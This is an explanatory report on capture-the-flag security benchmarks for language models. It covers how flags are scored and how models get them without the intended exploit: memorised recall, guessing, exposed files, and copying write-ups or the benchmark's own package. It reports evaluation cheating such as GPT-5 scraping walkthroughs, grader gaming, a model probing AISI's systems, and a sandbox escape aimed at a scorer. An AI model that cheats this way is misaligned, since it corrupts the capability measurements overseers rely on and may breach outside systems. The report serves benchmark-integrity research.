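# Exposed and memorised flags in language-model security benchmarks

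## Capture-the-flag benchmarks and how they are scored

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer-security contest in which organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a weakness in a website, program or cipher, and players score by exploiting the weakness and submitting the string. Since 2023 researchers have reused contest tasks to measure how well language models can attack computer systems. They assemble tasks into a benchmark, run a model on each one, and report the share for which it submitted the right flag. AI developers and government institutes use these scores when judging how dangerous a new model's hacking skills are. The scores rest on the assumption that a model that submits the right flag found it by exploiting the weakness, but the model may instead have read the flag in a file it could access or remembered it from training.

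Capture-the-flag contests date back to the 1993 DEF CON hacker conference, according to *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024). In attack-defence contests, teams guard their own systems while attacking everyone else's. Benchmark builders draw on Jeopardy-style contests, in which each task stands alone and ends in one flag that a program can check. Tasks usually fall into six categories: cryptography, forensics (recovering data from files or network recordings), web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), binary exploitation or "pwn" (hijacking a program through flaws such as memory errors), and miscellaneous.

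### One task from prompt to flag check

In an invented web task for beginners, the author builds a small bakery website and puts the flag, `demo{stale_but_valid}`, on the staff page. Flags usually have this form, with a short prefix, often naming the contest, followed by text in braces. The site decides who counts as staff by reading a cookie, a piece of text that a visitor's browser stores and sends back with each request. This is a weakness because visitors can edit their own cookies.

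The solver is an agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps. Its tool here is a shell, a text interface for running commands. The harness is the software that starts the website, gives the agent a separate Linux container (a sealed-off environment with its own files), sends it the task, runs the commands it issues, and checks the flag at the end. The short prompt gives the location of the bakery's secret recipe (the staff page), the site's address (`http://bakery:8080`), and the flag's format (`demo{...}`). A possible run, shown below, uses `curl`, a command-line program that fetches web pages.

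| Step | Agent's action | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `curl -i http://bakery:8080/` | Home page, with the header `Set-Cookie: role=customer` |
| 2 | `curl http://bakery:8080/staff` | `403 Forbidden: staff only` |
| 3 | `curl -b "role=staff" http://bakery:8080/staff` | Staff page, including `demo{stale_but_valid}` |
| 4 | Submit `demo{stale_but_valid}` | `Correct` |

The trace is this record plus any reasoning the model wrote between steps, such as a note after step 2 that the server may trust the cookie. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) represents each step of a trace as an action paired with the resulting observation. The exploit happens at step 3, but the flag check at step 4 examines only the submitted string.

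After a contest, players often publish write-ups explaining how they solved a task. A write-up of the bakery task would only need to explain that the site trusts the `role` cookie, so setting it to `staff` lets a player open the staff page. Many write-ups also include the flag.

### Five benchmarks

InterCode-CTF is the oldest of the five benchmarks that dominate this literature. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) built it from 100 tasks on picoCTF, a practice platform from Carnegie Mellon University. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places picoCTF at high-school level. Each task has an instruction, some assets (images, programs, source code) and a hidden flag. The harness copies the assets into an Ubuntu Linux file system and gives the agent a shell there. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses the benchmark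 with an agent that has two functions, one to run a shell command and one to submit a flag. After a wrong flag, the agent may try again or give up. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* left some tasks out of its experiments as unsolvable.

NYU CTF Bench is larger and harder. Its tasks come from the annual student and professional contest at New York University's Cybersecurity Awareness Week (CSAW). Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges and kept 200, from the qualifying and final rounds of 2017 to 2023, after checking by hand that each one still worked. About half are cryptography or reverse engineering. A JSON file describes each challenge. The harness gives the model the challenge's name, its description, the files that contestants received and, where there is a server to attack, its address. The JSON file also contains the correct flag. The harness withholds the flag from the model,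 along with any source files that contestants did not get. The number of usable tasks varies here too, because old software stops working. *CyberEvolver* (2026) excludes eight tasks that would not start reliably and uses 192.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) aims for professional-level difficulty. It uses 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024: Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The agent gets a description, starter files and a container running Kali Linux, a Linux distribution packed with security tools. Some tasks also run a server that the agent can reach only over the network. In the paper's worked example, the agent has a local copy of the server's code with a dummy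 flag, and the real flag is on the server. Each task also has subtasks, a series of questions leading up to the flag, which experimenters can use to give partial credit. In "unguided" mode, the agent does not see the subtasks and is scored pass or fail.

The Hack The Box set is a separate collection of 50 tasks from the training-platform company of the same name. *D-CIPHER* (2025), a paper on an agent system where one model plans and others carry out the commands, lists 30 cryptography and 20 reverse-engineering tasks in the set. The agent starts with the task description and the challenge files in a Linux container.

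CTFTiny is a subset of NYU CTF Bench, so it is cheap to run, but results on the two are not independent. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, chose its 50 tasks to range from hard (solved by three or fewer of 12 earlier agent configurations) to very easy (solved by nine or more). The solving agent receives the same material as in the parent benchmark. A second model, which grades the quality of the attempt, also receives an expert's or author's write-up for every task.

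Solutions to most of these tasks could circulate before the benchmarks existed. The CSAW rounds had ended before NYU CTF Bench appeared in 2024, some of them seven years earlier, and picoCTF is a public practice site whose players post write-ups freely. The Cybench contests had also finished, but Zhang and colleagues chose recent ones to limit the overlap with training data. Nearly half of their tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data of all but one of the models they tested ended. But all of the tasks predate the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives as May 2026. It is unclear how many solutions to the Hack The Box set were public beforehand.

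### From flag to score

The flag check compares the agent's submission with the reference flag and returns 1 or 0. Harnesses differ in how strictly they compare. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran a 39-task version of Cybench, allowing three submissions per attempt and checking them with a case-insensitive substring match. On the bakery task, this check would accept the answer "I found DEMO{STALE_BUT_VALID} on the staff page", which an exact match would reject.

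Some harnesses do not require a submission. In Cybench's original evaluator, a task also counts as solved if the flag appears in a command's output. *D-CIPHER* accepts the correct flag anywhere in the models' conversation, because only the planning model can submit and another model may find the flag but fail to pass it on. Flags are long and distinctive, so an unrelated string will rarely match. But under this rule the bakery run would have scored at step 3, whether or not the agent noticed the flag.

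String comparison works well for rejecting false claims, because a made-up flag doesn't match the reference flag and is scored as a failure. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-source attack frameworks and found that 8 of them produced a made-up flag on at least one challenge, for instance by mistaking a stretch of encoded text for the flag.

Language models give different answers on different runs, so researchers often attempt each task several times. The usual measures are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Suppose an agent tries four tasks three times each:

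| Task | Successes in 3 attempts | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 50% | 67% | 75% |

The general formula for one task, with n attempts of which c succeed, is pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random all failed. Task C has three possible pairs of attempts, one of which contains only failures, so its pass@2 is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

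So the same runs can yield 50% or 75%, and a score means little without its k. Shao and colleagues report pass@1 from first attempts in the CTFTiny paper. Kassianik and colleagues average three runs per task, which estimates pass@1 with less noise. *CyberEvolver* charts the best published results on NYU CTF Bench and uses a pass@3 figure for one entry.

Evaluators also limit each attempt, and these limits affect the score. Milner and colleagues, who tested six models on 240 tasks from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, CTFTiny and the Hack The Box set, stopped each attempt at $3 of model use and counted anything beyond that as a failure. *D-CIPHER* has the same $3 budget and also limits the number of rounds to 30 for the planning model and 100 for each model that carries out a command sequence. Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of Cybench with a budget of $2.10 per attempt.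 When they rescored the same runs without counting successes that had cost more than $0.80, the figure fell to 76.1%.

Refusals also count as failures. In the same experiments, Claude Fable 5 declined all 117 attempts (39 tasks, three times each) and scored 0%. Kassianik and colleagues attribute this score to the model's policy filters and do not treat it as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

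### Who relies on the scores

Developers publish CTF results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The cyber section of Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives separate results for web, cryptography, pwn, reverse-engineering and network challenges, followed by results for Cybench, a public benchmark. Cybench soon stopped being informative. According to *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both reached a pass@1 of 1.00 on the 35 tasks that the company runs. By July 2026, the cyber evaluations in the Claude Opus 5 card no longer included Cybench. The card lists five others, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and adds outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

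OpenAI still reports CTF results in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), which covers tests under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. The cybersecurity section lists CTF challenges alongside CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real web applications, and a cyber range, which is a simulated network. The framework is concerned with much greater capabilities than solving CTF challenges. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's post on preparing the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, a model meets the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's evaluation of Astra under the framework included automated tests, and the company also brought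 in an outside evaluator, Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three challenge suites. On one of them, FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The Decoder reports that AISI has its own suite of 95 CTF tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI also tests both models on simulated company networks, and cautions that these controlled tests may not reflect what ordinary users can get from the public product.

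Such comparisons depend heavily on small differences in score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were close to their maximum score, which hid a large gap in the models' ability to develop exploits. The 2.8 points between the two models on AISI's expert tasks would be fewer than three tasks even if all 95 tasks were in that tier, so a few wrongly credited flags could reverse the order.

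## What a correct flag proves, and the other ways to get one

A passed flag check shows that the correct string appeared in the run. To conclude that the agent exploited the weakness, an evaluator also has to establish four premises: the model did not already know the flag, the flag was too hard to guess, the agent could not read it without the exploit, and the agent did not fetch it from elsewhere. If any of these is false, an agent can score without the skill the task is meant to test. The table applies these premises to the bakery task, whose flag is on a staff page that the site shows to anyone with the cookie `role=staff`.

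| Premise | Route that breaks it | How it could happen in the bakery task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model did not know the flag beforehand | Memorised recall | The model saw a write-up in training and submits the flag without visiting the site |
| The flag was too hard to guess | Guessing | The author chose `demo{bread}`, and the agent tries baking words |
| The agent could not read the flag without the exploit | Direct exposure | The author left a copy of the staff page in the agent's own container |
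| The agent did not fetch the flag from elsewhere | External lookup | The agent downloads a player's write-up and copies the flag |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits the soundness of a benchmark into two conditions. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the checker indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the skill under test. The four premises belong to the "only if" part of task validity, so they can fail even when the checker works perfectly.

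### The four routes

Memorised recall means that the model produces a flag it learned in training, when no file, web page or command output in the run has shown it. Training-data contamination is broader because it describes what the training data contained, and a model may have trained on a write-up without being able to reproduce the flag. Keeping a benchmark private does not always prevent contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) separates leaks of a benchmark's items from leaks of the material behind them, according to whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. For a task reused from a public contest, withholding it often would not have helped, because players had posted the solution before the benchmark existed.

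A model guesses a flag when it makes one up from the prompt or the task's theme and happens to be right. Sixteen random hexadecimal digits have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, too many to guess. A four-digit flag such as `demo{4821}` has only 10,000, so three submissions have a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. But if the harness accepts the flag anywhere in the agent's output, the agent can be certain to score by printing all 10,000 candidates. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues includes checks against both guessing and this kind of listing.

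The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its records of Cybench runs for guessed flags. Every model shown in its analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one task, often by combining words from the prompt, but no guess succeeded. So when a model gives a long, correct flag without showing any work that led to it, the model more likely recalled the flag than guessed it.

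Direct exposure means that the agent can read the flag in its prompt, files or environment without the intended exploit. For example, CAISI found that agents had read a Cybench flag in an accidentally included configuration file. Many honest solutions also end with reading a file, because an attacker who has broken into a server still has to open `flag.txt`, but in an exposure case the agent had no barrier to get past.

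An exposed flag is a defect in the task whether or not a given agent uses it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined tasks in the AutoLab benchmark and found that several agents did the work properly even when a shortcut was open. The paper concludes that a benchmark's validity cannot depend on current agents declining a shortcut, since a later agent may take it.

External lookup is when the agent fetches the flag or a solution from outside the task during the run. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave an agent web search and divided its use of public solutions into "Copy Flag" cases, where it took the flag itself from an outside source, and "Search Write-up" cases, where it retrieved a published solution and used it to solve the task. An agent that follows a write-up may still have to carry out the exploit, but one that copies the flag doesn't need to interact with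 the target at all. CAISI shows GPT-5 copying a flag on Cybench by downloading online walkthroughs with `curl`, searching the text for the flag's usual prefix and submitting the match in its next turn.

### Derivation and unplanned exploits

A model can earn a correct flag that no tool output has shown by deriving it from the task material. Suppose a beginner's cryptography task consists of the text `qrzb{elr_orsber_abba}`, encoded with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A model can reverse the shift in its reasoning and submit `demo{rye_before_noon}` without running a command. Derivation resembles recall in a trace because in both cases the flag first appears in the model's own words, but here the reasoning leads from the ciphertext to the answer.

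Even when all four premises hold, they support only the conclusion that the agent got past some barrier, which may not be the one the author built. In the bakery task, an agent might ignore the cookie and find that the search box passes its input straight to the database, which then returns the staff page's contents. This is a real exploit of the target, though not one the author planned. The run is good evidence that the agent can attack websites, but it provides no evidence that the agent would notice that the site wrongly trusts the cookie. The solve should probably count if the benchmark reports overall web-hacking skill, but it should not if the benchmark reports success on particular vulnerabilities.

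CVE-Bench, which uses known web vulnerabilities, reports the narrower kind of result. Its tasks have no flag to submit. The agent has to cause a specified effect on a server, such as making it stop responding, and the scoring system checks for that effect. In one run described by CAISI, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server went down. The attack worked on the real target, but it was not evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the intended vulnerability.

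CAISI calls this grader gaming, which means getting a high score from the automatic scoring without solving the intended task. Angulo and colleagues distinguish it from obtaining an answer improperly by asking whether the agent changed what it knew about the answer or what the scorer would do with an answer it already had. For example, an agent that breaks into the harness to read the flag has obtained the answer, while one that alters the harness so that any string passes has gamed the grader. A single incident can involve more than one of these. In July 2026, models under test on a cyber benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into outside systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first reported that the breach reached an answer key, but independent investigators found that the attack was aimed at the scorer. In both accounts, the models also derived the tasks' answers during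 the runs.

### How evaluators draw the lines

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, say a model cheats on an evaluation when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is built, in a way that makes the result invalid. They divide cheating into grader gaming and solution contamination. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, whether from files in the environment or pages on the web. CAISI distinguishes this from training-data contamination, because an agent can look up a benchmark that appeared after its training ended.

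The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action the agent takes to reach its goal by a shortcut or unintended solution, when the action is outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. Each task has its own scope and rules. Common examples of cheating are searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that is not the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

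Lee and colleagues define cheating more narrowly, as relying on earlier write-ups instead of solving the task directly. In their terms, cheating happens during the run, while contamination happens before it, when the model memorises benchmark data in training.

| Route | CAISI | AISI | Lee and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised recall | Training-data contamination, a separate problem | Outside the definition | Contamination |
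| Guessing | An unsuccessful form of cheating | Cheating if the task's rules or scope exclude it | Not covered |
| Direct exposure | Solution contamination | Cheating if the task's rules or scope exclude it | Not covered |
| External lookup | Solution contamination | Cheating if the task's rules or scope exclude it | Cheating |

A model that remembers the bakery flag can submit it at once, without searching for or attacking anything. Every task allows submitting a flag, so a definition of cheating based on prohibited actions does not cover recall. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and reports that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated their results. Because AISI defines cheating this way, that assurance does not extend to recalled flags. If public solutions exist for any of the tasks, recall needs a separate check.

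Evaluators can forbid recall, but compliance is hard to verify because a remembered method can look just like a quick insight. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues added an instruction that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." A model that submits a remembered flag has disobeyed this instruction. Angulo and colleagues do not accept such instructions as a safeguard, since the evaluator would be relying on the system under test to obey them.

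Rule-based definitions also depend on how well the rules are written. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes prompts that were too permissive or too strict. The agency's old Cybench prompts did not tell models that they could not look up flags or walkthroughs, so an agent that did so broke no stated rule. Its old CVE-Bench prompt banned looking up any additional information about the vulnerability. Read literally, this ruled out downloading the target's source code, which the evaluators thought reasonable because human researchers often do it.

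NIST's *Background* avoids this by looking to the evaluator's intent. The validity of the measurement does not depend on whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something improper. AISI likewise applies its label without implying that a model meant to deceive. But an evaluator's intent is harder to check than a written rule, particularly for an outsider. An audit by Angulo and colleagues gives some evidence of how hard such judgements are. Two outside coders applied a written manual to system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and agreed in 55% of cases on whether a document dealt with answers obtained during the run. Ten of the 18 disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether the question applied to the document. The coders were reading reports, not traces, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often reviewers of individual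 runs would agree.

### Four hard cases

A beginner's reverse-engineering task contains a program with its flag stored as plain text. The agent finds it by running `strings`, which lists the readable text in a file. If the task's author wanted to teach players to use `strings`, this is the intended solution. If the author wanted them to work out a password check and forgot to remove the flag from a debugging message, the same result is direct exposure. The command and output are identical in both cases, so a rule that treats every flag found with `strings` as a shortcut will reject legitimate solutions. Milner and colleagues make the same point about this command and concede that on trivial tasks even a human reviewer cannot always tell an exploit from a shortcut. Reviewers need to know what the author intended, and CAISI found that its automated reviewers became much more reliable on CTF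 tasks once they had the intended solutions.

The ROT13 task is harder to judge if it comes from a famous contest, because the model may remember the flag and then write a tidy explanation of the cipher around it. Correct letter-by-letter work supports derivation but does not exclude memory. A fresh message in the same cipher would help, because a model that can reverse the shift should decode it too. The harder the calculation, the less likely it is that the model did it without tools. Shifting 17 letters is easy, but AES, the standard modern cipher, puts each block of data through at least ten rounds of scrambling. If a model names the flag in an AES-encrypted file without running any code, derivation is hard to believe.

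In a third case, the model recognises the bakery task from a write-up and remembers the method but not the flag. It skips the home page, sets `role=staff` and reads the flag from the server. All four premises hold, and the exploit took place. The run shows that the agent can carry out the attack, but gives little reason to think it could have found the weakness unaided. Under the AISI definition, nothing is wrong with the run. Under Angulo and colleagues' standard, it is contaminated if the score is meant to measure discovery, because the model reached the flag without using that skill. The boundary between memory and expertise is not sharp here. Nobody would object to a model checking whether a site trusts its cookies, which any web-security course teaches, but remembering the answer for this particular site is open to objection.

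Finally, suppose the model first writes that the flag is probably `demo{stale_but_valid}`, then tests the site, edits the cookie and reads the same string on the staff page. It would be wrong to discard the run because the model recalled the flag first, since the trace shows a working exploit. But the run is weaker evidence of discovery, because a model that remembers the flag has probably also seen the explanation that accompanied it. If the model had submitted the flag before visiting the site, it would have scored by recall, and a harness that stops at the first correct submission would not have recorded whether the model could carry out the exploit.

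### Is looking up a solution cheating?

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named the general form of this problem. It defines search-time contamination as a retrieval step that returns clues about an answer because the retrieved page derives from the evaluation set. A copy of the test with its answers is contamination under this definition, but an encyclopaedia article that happens to contain the answer is ordinary evidence. Unlike training-data contamination, the leak occurs during the run, so it can affect a model whose training data was clean.

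Han and colleagues tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on general question-and-answer benchmarks. For about 3% of questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, the agent replaced its own incorrect answer with the one in the dataset. When the experimenters blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Their detector matched only Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name, so it could not detect copies elsewhere. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, one agent's score roughly tripled with search enabled, but blocking Hugging Face reduced scores only modestly. The rest of the gain could have come from legitimate sources, undetected copies or both.

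*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades contamination in three levels: search results that reveal benchmark names or question identifiers, pages that give context about the question, and pages that contain the question with its answer. This scale fits CTF tasks awkwardly because, unlike a quiz answer, a flag is an arbitrary token, and the task tests whether the solver can work out how to get it. A write-up with the flag blanked out therefore gives away nearly everything the task was testing, even though it omits the answer.

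One argument for treating lookup as normal work is that people who do security also look things up. Lee and colleagues note that contest players typically begin by searching for relevant techniques and related cases, which the paper does not count as cheating. In one of their runs, an agent searched for common exploitation techniques, read a public CTF tutorial and applied what it learned to the target program. An agent without web search solved the same task by examining the program directly, so the tutorial was helpful but not necessary. CAISI lists documentation and "cheat sheets" for software among the legitimate uses it observed, and says that full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of what a model can do. A test that forbids ordinary tools may understate the danger from an attacker who has them.

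The case against lookup is that these tasks were built to test something else. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary capability benchmarks pose new questions to test reasoning, rarely need recent or obscure information, and don't measure how well a model searches. No write-up exists yet for a task in a live contest or for a vulnerability that nobody has discovered, so an agent that succeeds by reading one has used help that would be missing in the situations that worry evaluators most. Lookup also raises a fairness problem, since NIST points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

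FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their factors, shows how similar the two kinds of lookup can be. Some encryption keys are secure only as long as nobody can factor a large number. CAISI counts consulting FactorDB on cryptography tasks as legitimate, and real attackers use it too. But anyone can add entries, and if an earlier player had entered the factors of the number used in the task, a model that looked them up would be getting part of that player's solution.

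Much of the disagreement goes away once the evaluator states what the score is supposed to show. A task solved from its own write-up does not show that an agent can find and exploit undocumented flaws, which is the kind of ability OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. But if the claim is that an agent can break into systems with known flaws and public instructions for exploiting them, finding and following those instructions is part of the skill. Using general documentation is compatible with both claims, but copying the flag supports neither, because a string found on a blog gives no access to a real system.

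CAISI's revised CVE-Bench prompt explicitly allows models to download and inspect the target's source code, but forbids them to look up detailed analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI's draft guidance treats the decision about internet access as particularly consequential. Benchmarks do not always specify whether to allow it. While investigating cheating, CAISI learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about which setting to use.

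## Flags left readable in prompts, task files and public packages

A benchmark builder has to store each flag in at least two places, in the target for the agent to capture and in the harness to check submissions. Direct exposure occurs when the agent can read either copy without using the exploit, or when another copy is left where the agent can read it. The causes are mostly ordinary packaging errors.

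The table shows what belongs in each part of the bakery task and what the agent should be able to read.

| Place | What it should hold | Can the agent read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The goal, the site's address and the format `demo{...}` | Yes |
| Agent's container | Shell tools and any starter files | Yes |
| Bakery server | The website, with the flag on the staff page | The staff page only through the exploit |
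| Harness's records | The task's settings and the correct flag | No |

### Prompts, starter files and configuration

A model doesn't have to search for a flag that is in its prompt. A builder can put one there by pasting the real flag where the prompt should show only the format, or by importing a task's page from a contest site after the contest has ended, along with hints or comments that give the answer away. Hints are a particular risk when a task is a series of questions and the last answer is the flag. Code that reveals earlier answers to help the agent has to stop before it reveals the flag.

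Contest authors often keep a whole task in one folder, with the files for players next to the server's code, a working solution and private notes. If a builder copies the entire folder into the agent's container as starter files, the agent gets the solution too. Many tasks also give players a local copy of the server's code to study. This copy should contain a dummy flag, as in the earlier Cybench example, but a builder may forget to replace the real one.

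One NYU CTF Bench task that Lee and colleagues describe maintains this separation. The program that players download contains an instruction to print a flag file, but the file is on the server, so the agent has to send the server the right input to make it run that instruction. CAISI also saw agents on Cybench and CVE-Bench edit their local copy of the target's code to weaken its protections, presumably to change the real target. This never worked, because the server was running its own copy.

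Forensics and reverse-engineering tasks are harder to package because their starter files often have to contain the flag in hidden or encoded form. The mistake is leaving a readable copy beside it, such as the original text file that the author encrypted. A builder can't simply remove every file that contains the flag, since one of them may be the puzzle.

CAISI's agents found the Cybench flag in a task's configuration file, which they were technically able to open. A configuration file typically lists the containers to start and the files to copy, and it may also contain the flag. The agent does not need this file, but a harness that copies a task's whole folder will copy it too. NYU CTF Bench has the same risk because each task's JSON file contains both the flag and the description meant for the model. CAISI does not say which models found the flag or in how many runs, so the effect on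 its Cybench scores is unknown.

### Environment variables, version history and build leftovers

An environment variable is a named setting that a program receives when it starts. Builders can use one to give a server its flag, so they can change the flag without rebuilding the server. But programs normally pass their variables on to any program they start. If the agent's shell runs in the server's container, or if the builder gives every container the same settings, the shell may receive the flag too. A builder who checks only the files in the agent's container can miss this, because the flag may not be in any of them.

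Many authors keep their work in Git, which stores earlier versions of a project. A flag that an author thought they had deleted can therefore remain in those versions, and a builder who copies the project with its history copies the flag too.

The documented example comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are to fix old bugs in real projects. Other evaluators had reported that the projects' Git histories included changes made after the bug. CAISI searched its own records and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed such changes. In one run, the model found a change to the tests for the problem it was fixing. CAISI found no case in which the model had viewed the official fix. In a CTF task, a single old version containing the flag would be enough to give away the answer, because the agent would only have to copy one line.

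Building and testing a task also produces files not meant for publication, such as logs, temporary copies of the flag and saved output from the author's test run. CAISI lists solution-related files left in the environment as a known cause of leaks and credits OpenAI with describing the problem. Container images can keep such files even after the builder deletes them. An image consists of layers, roughly one per build step, and deleting a file in a later step leaves it in the earlier layer. An agent inside the running container normally can't see the deleted file, but anyone who downloads the image can recover it.

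Earlier attempts can also leave files behind. Suppose an agent solves the bakery task honestly and saves the staff page to disk. If the harness starts the next attempt in the same container, the next agent can read the flag from that file. If both attempts count towards the same pass@3 score, that score would not change, because one success is already enough. But the average over the three runs would rise, as would the score of any other model that later used the container.

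### Harnesses that give the model the answer

The harness holds the correct flag and also writes much of the text that the model reads, so a small programming mistake can put the flag in that text. For example, the code that builds the prompt may insert a task's entire record instead of only the name, description and address. The model then has the answer before it takes its first step, even if the containers are set up perfectly.

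Error messages can also expose a flag. A programmer testing a harness may find it useful for the flag check to print both the expected and the submitted string. If that message reaches the agent, one wrong guess on the bakery task reveals `demo{stale_but_valid}`.

Comments from a second model could also leak a solution. The grading model in the CTFTiny experiments had a write-up for every task, which is safe as long as the solving agent never sees the write-up or the grader's comments on it. If a harness returned those comments during an attempt, they could reveal the solution even with the flag removed.

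In these cases, the model receives the answer without looking for it, but some models do look. AISI describes a cyber evaluation that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and nothing leaked, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. A builder therefore can't assume that the harness's records are safe just because they are outside the agent's container.

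### Web search on NYU CTF Bench

Even a well-packaged task may have its flag on a public website. To find out how much this matters, Lee and colleagues added a web search tool to the D-CIPHER agent system and compared its pass@3 with and without the tool on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a budget of about $3 per attempt.

With search, the agent solved 24.07% of the tasks, compared with 12.59% without it. Three models each tried 180 tasks, so these rates equal 130 and 68 solves out of 540. Lee and colleagues found 71 cheating attempts in the logs. The agent copied the flag in 63 of them and worked from a write-up in the other 8. Its sources included players' blogs, GitHub and CTFtime, a site that tracks contests. Lee and colleagues found clear evidence of cheating on 21.8% of the tasks from 2017 and 22.7% of those from 2018,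 and describe the rates for other years as similarly notable.

Search added 62 solves, fewer than the 71 logged attempts, so copying and write-ups could account for the whole gain. If every attempt had produced a separate solve, the other 59 solves would give a score of 10.9%, slightly below the score without search. This is only a rough check, because some attempts may have failed and several may have concerned the same task. The agent might also have solved some of the tasks itself if it had not found the flag first.

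The agent's prompt for binary-exploitation tasks required every plan to begin with a web search, and its sample plan began by researching "techniques and solutions" for the type of challenge. The default prompt also told the agent to start with a search. An agent that found a published solution had done roughly what its prompt asked, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents look for answers on their own. It does show that answers to many of the benchmark's tasks were easy to find, even for models that were no longer the strongest available.

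### When the benchmark's own package contains the flags

In one run, the agent was working on a reverse-engineering task from the 2018 final and got the flag from NYU CTF Bench's public Python package, which researchers use to load the benchmark's tasks. The agent opened the benchmark's documentation, installed the package, listed the tasks and retrieved the name, flag and files for its own task. Lee and colleagues report that the package gave direct access to every flag in the benchmark.

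A harness needs a task's description to write the prompt, its files to set up the container and its flag to check the answer, so keeping all three in one record is convenient. The package, working normally, made that record available to anyone who installed it, including the agent being tested.

This case falls between external lookup and direct exposure. It counts as lookup because the agent fetched the package from outside the task during the run. If the evaluator had installed the package on the agent's machine before the run because the harness needed it, the agent could have read the same record without using the network, and that would be direct exposure.

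An evaluator would clearly label this run as lookup, because the agent downloaded the package. But that label can mislead a builder about the cause. Although builders can't control what contest players post on their blogs, they do decide whether their own package includes readable flags, so a builder should treat this run as a packaging defect. The same applies to another copying case, in which the agent downloaded material from what appears to be the benchmark team's own GitHub account.

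Blocking search engines would not reliably stop agents from finding published answers, because evaluators may still let them install packages to get the tools they need. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified for this reason. OpenAI's o3 used that access to read newer versions of the software it was supposed to fix, in which the bug was already corrected. It fetched them from GitHub or installed the latest release with a package manager. CAISI found two successful solutions of this kind among 498 tasks.

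### Why tasks made for people become exposed

Turning a contest task into a benchmark can expose a flag that was secure in the original contest. Contest players download a few files and connect to a server, while the organisers keep the solution scripts and configuration. A benchmark's evaluator has all of these, often on one machine, so the benchmark's builder has to recreate the separation between what players could see and what the organisers kept.

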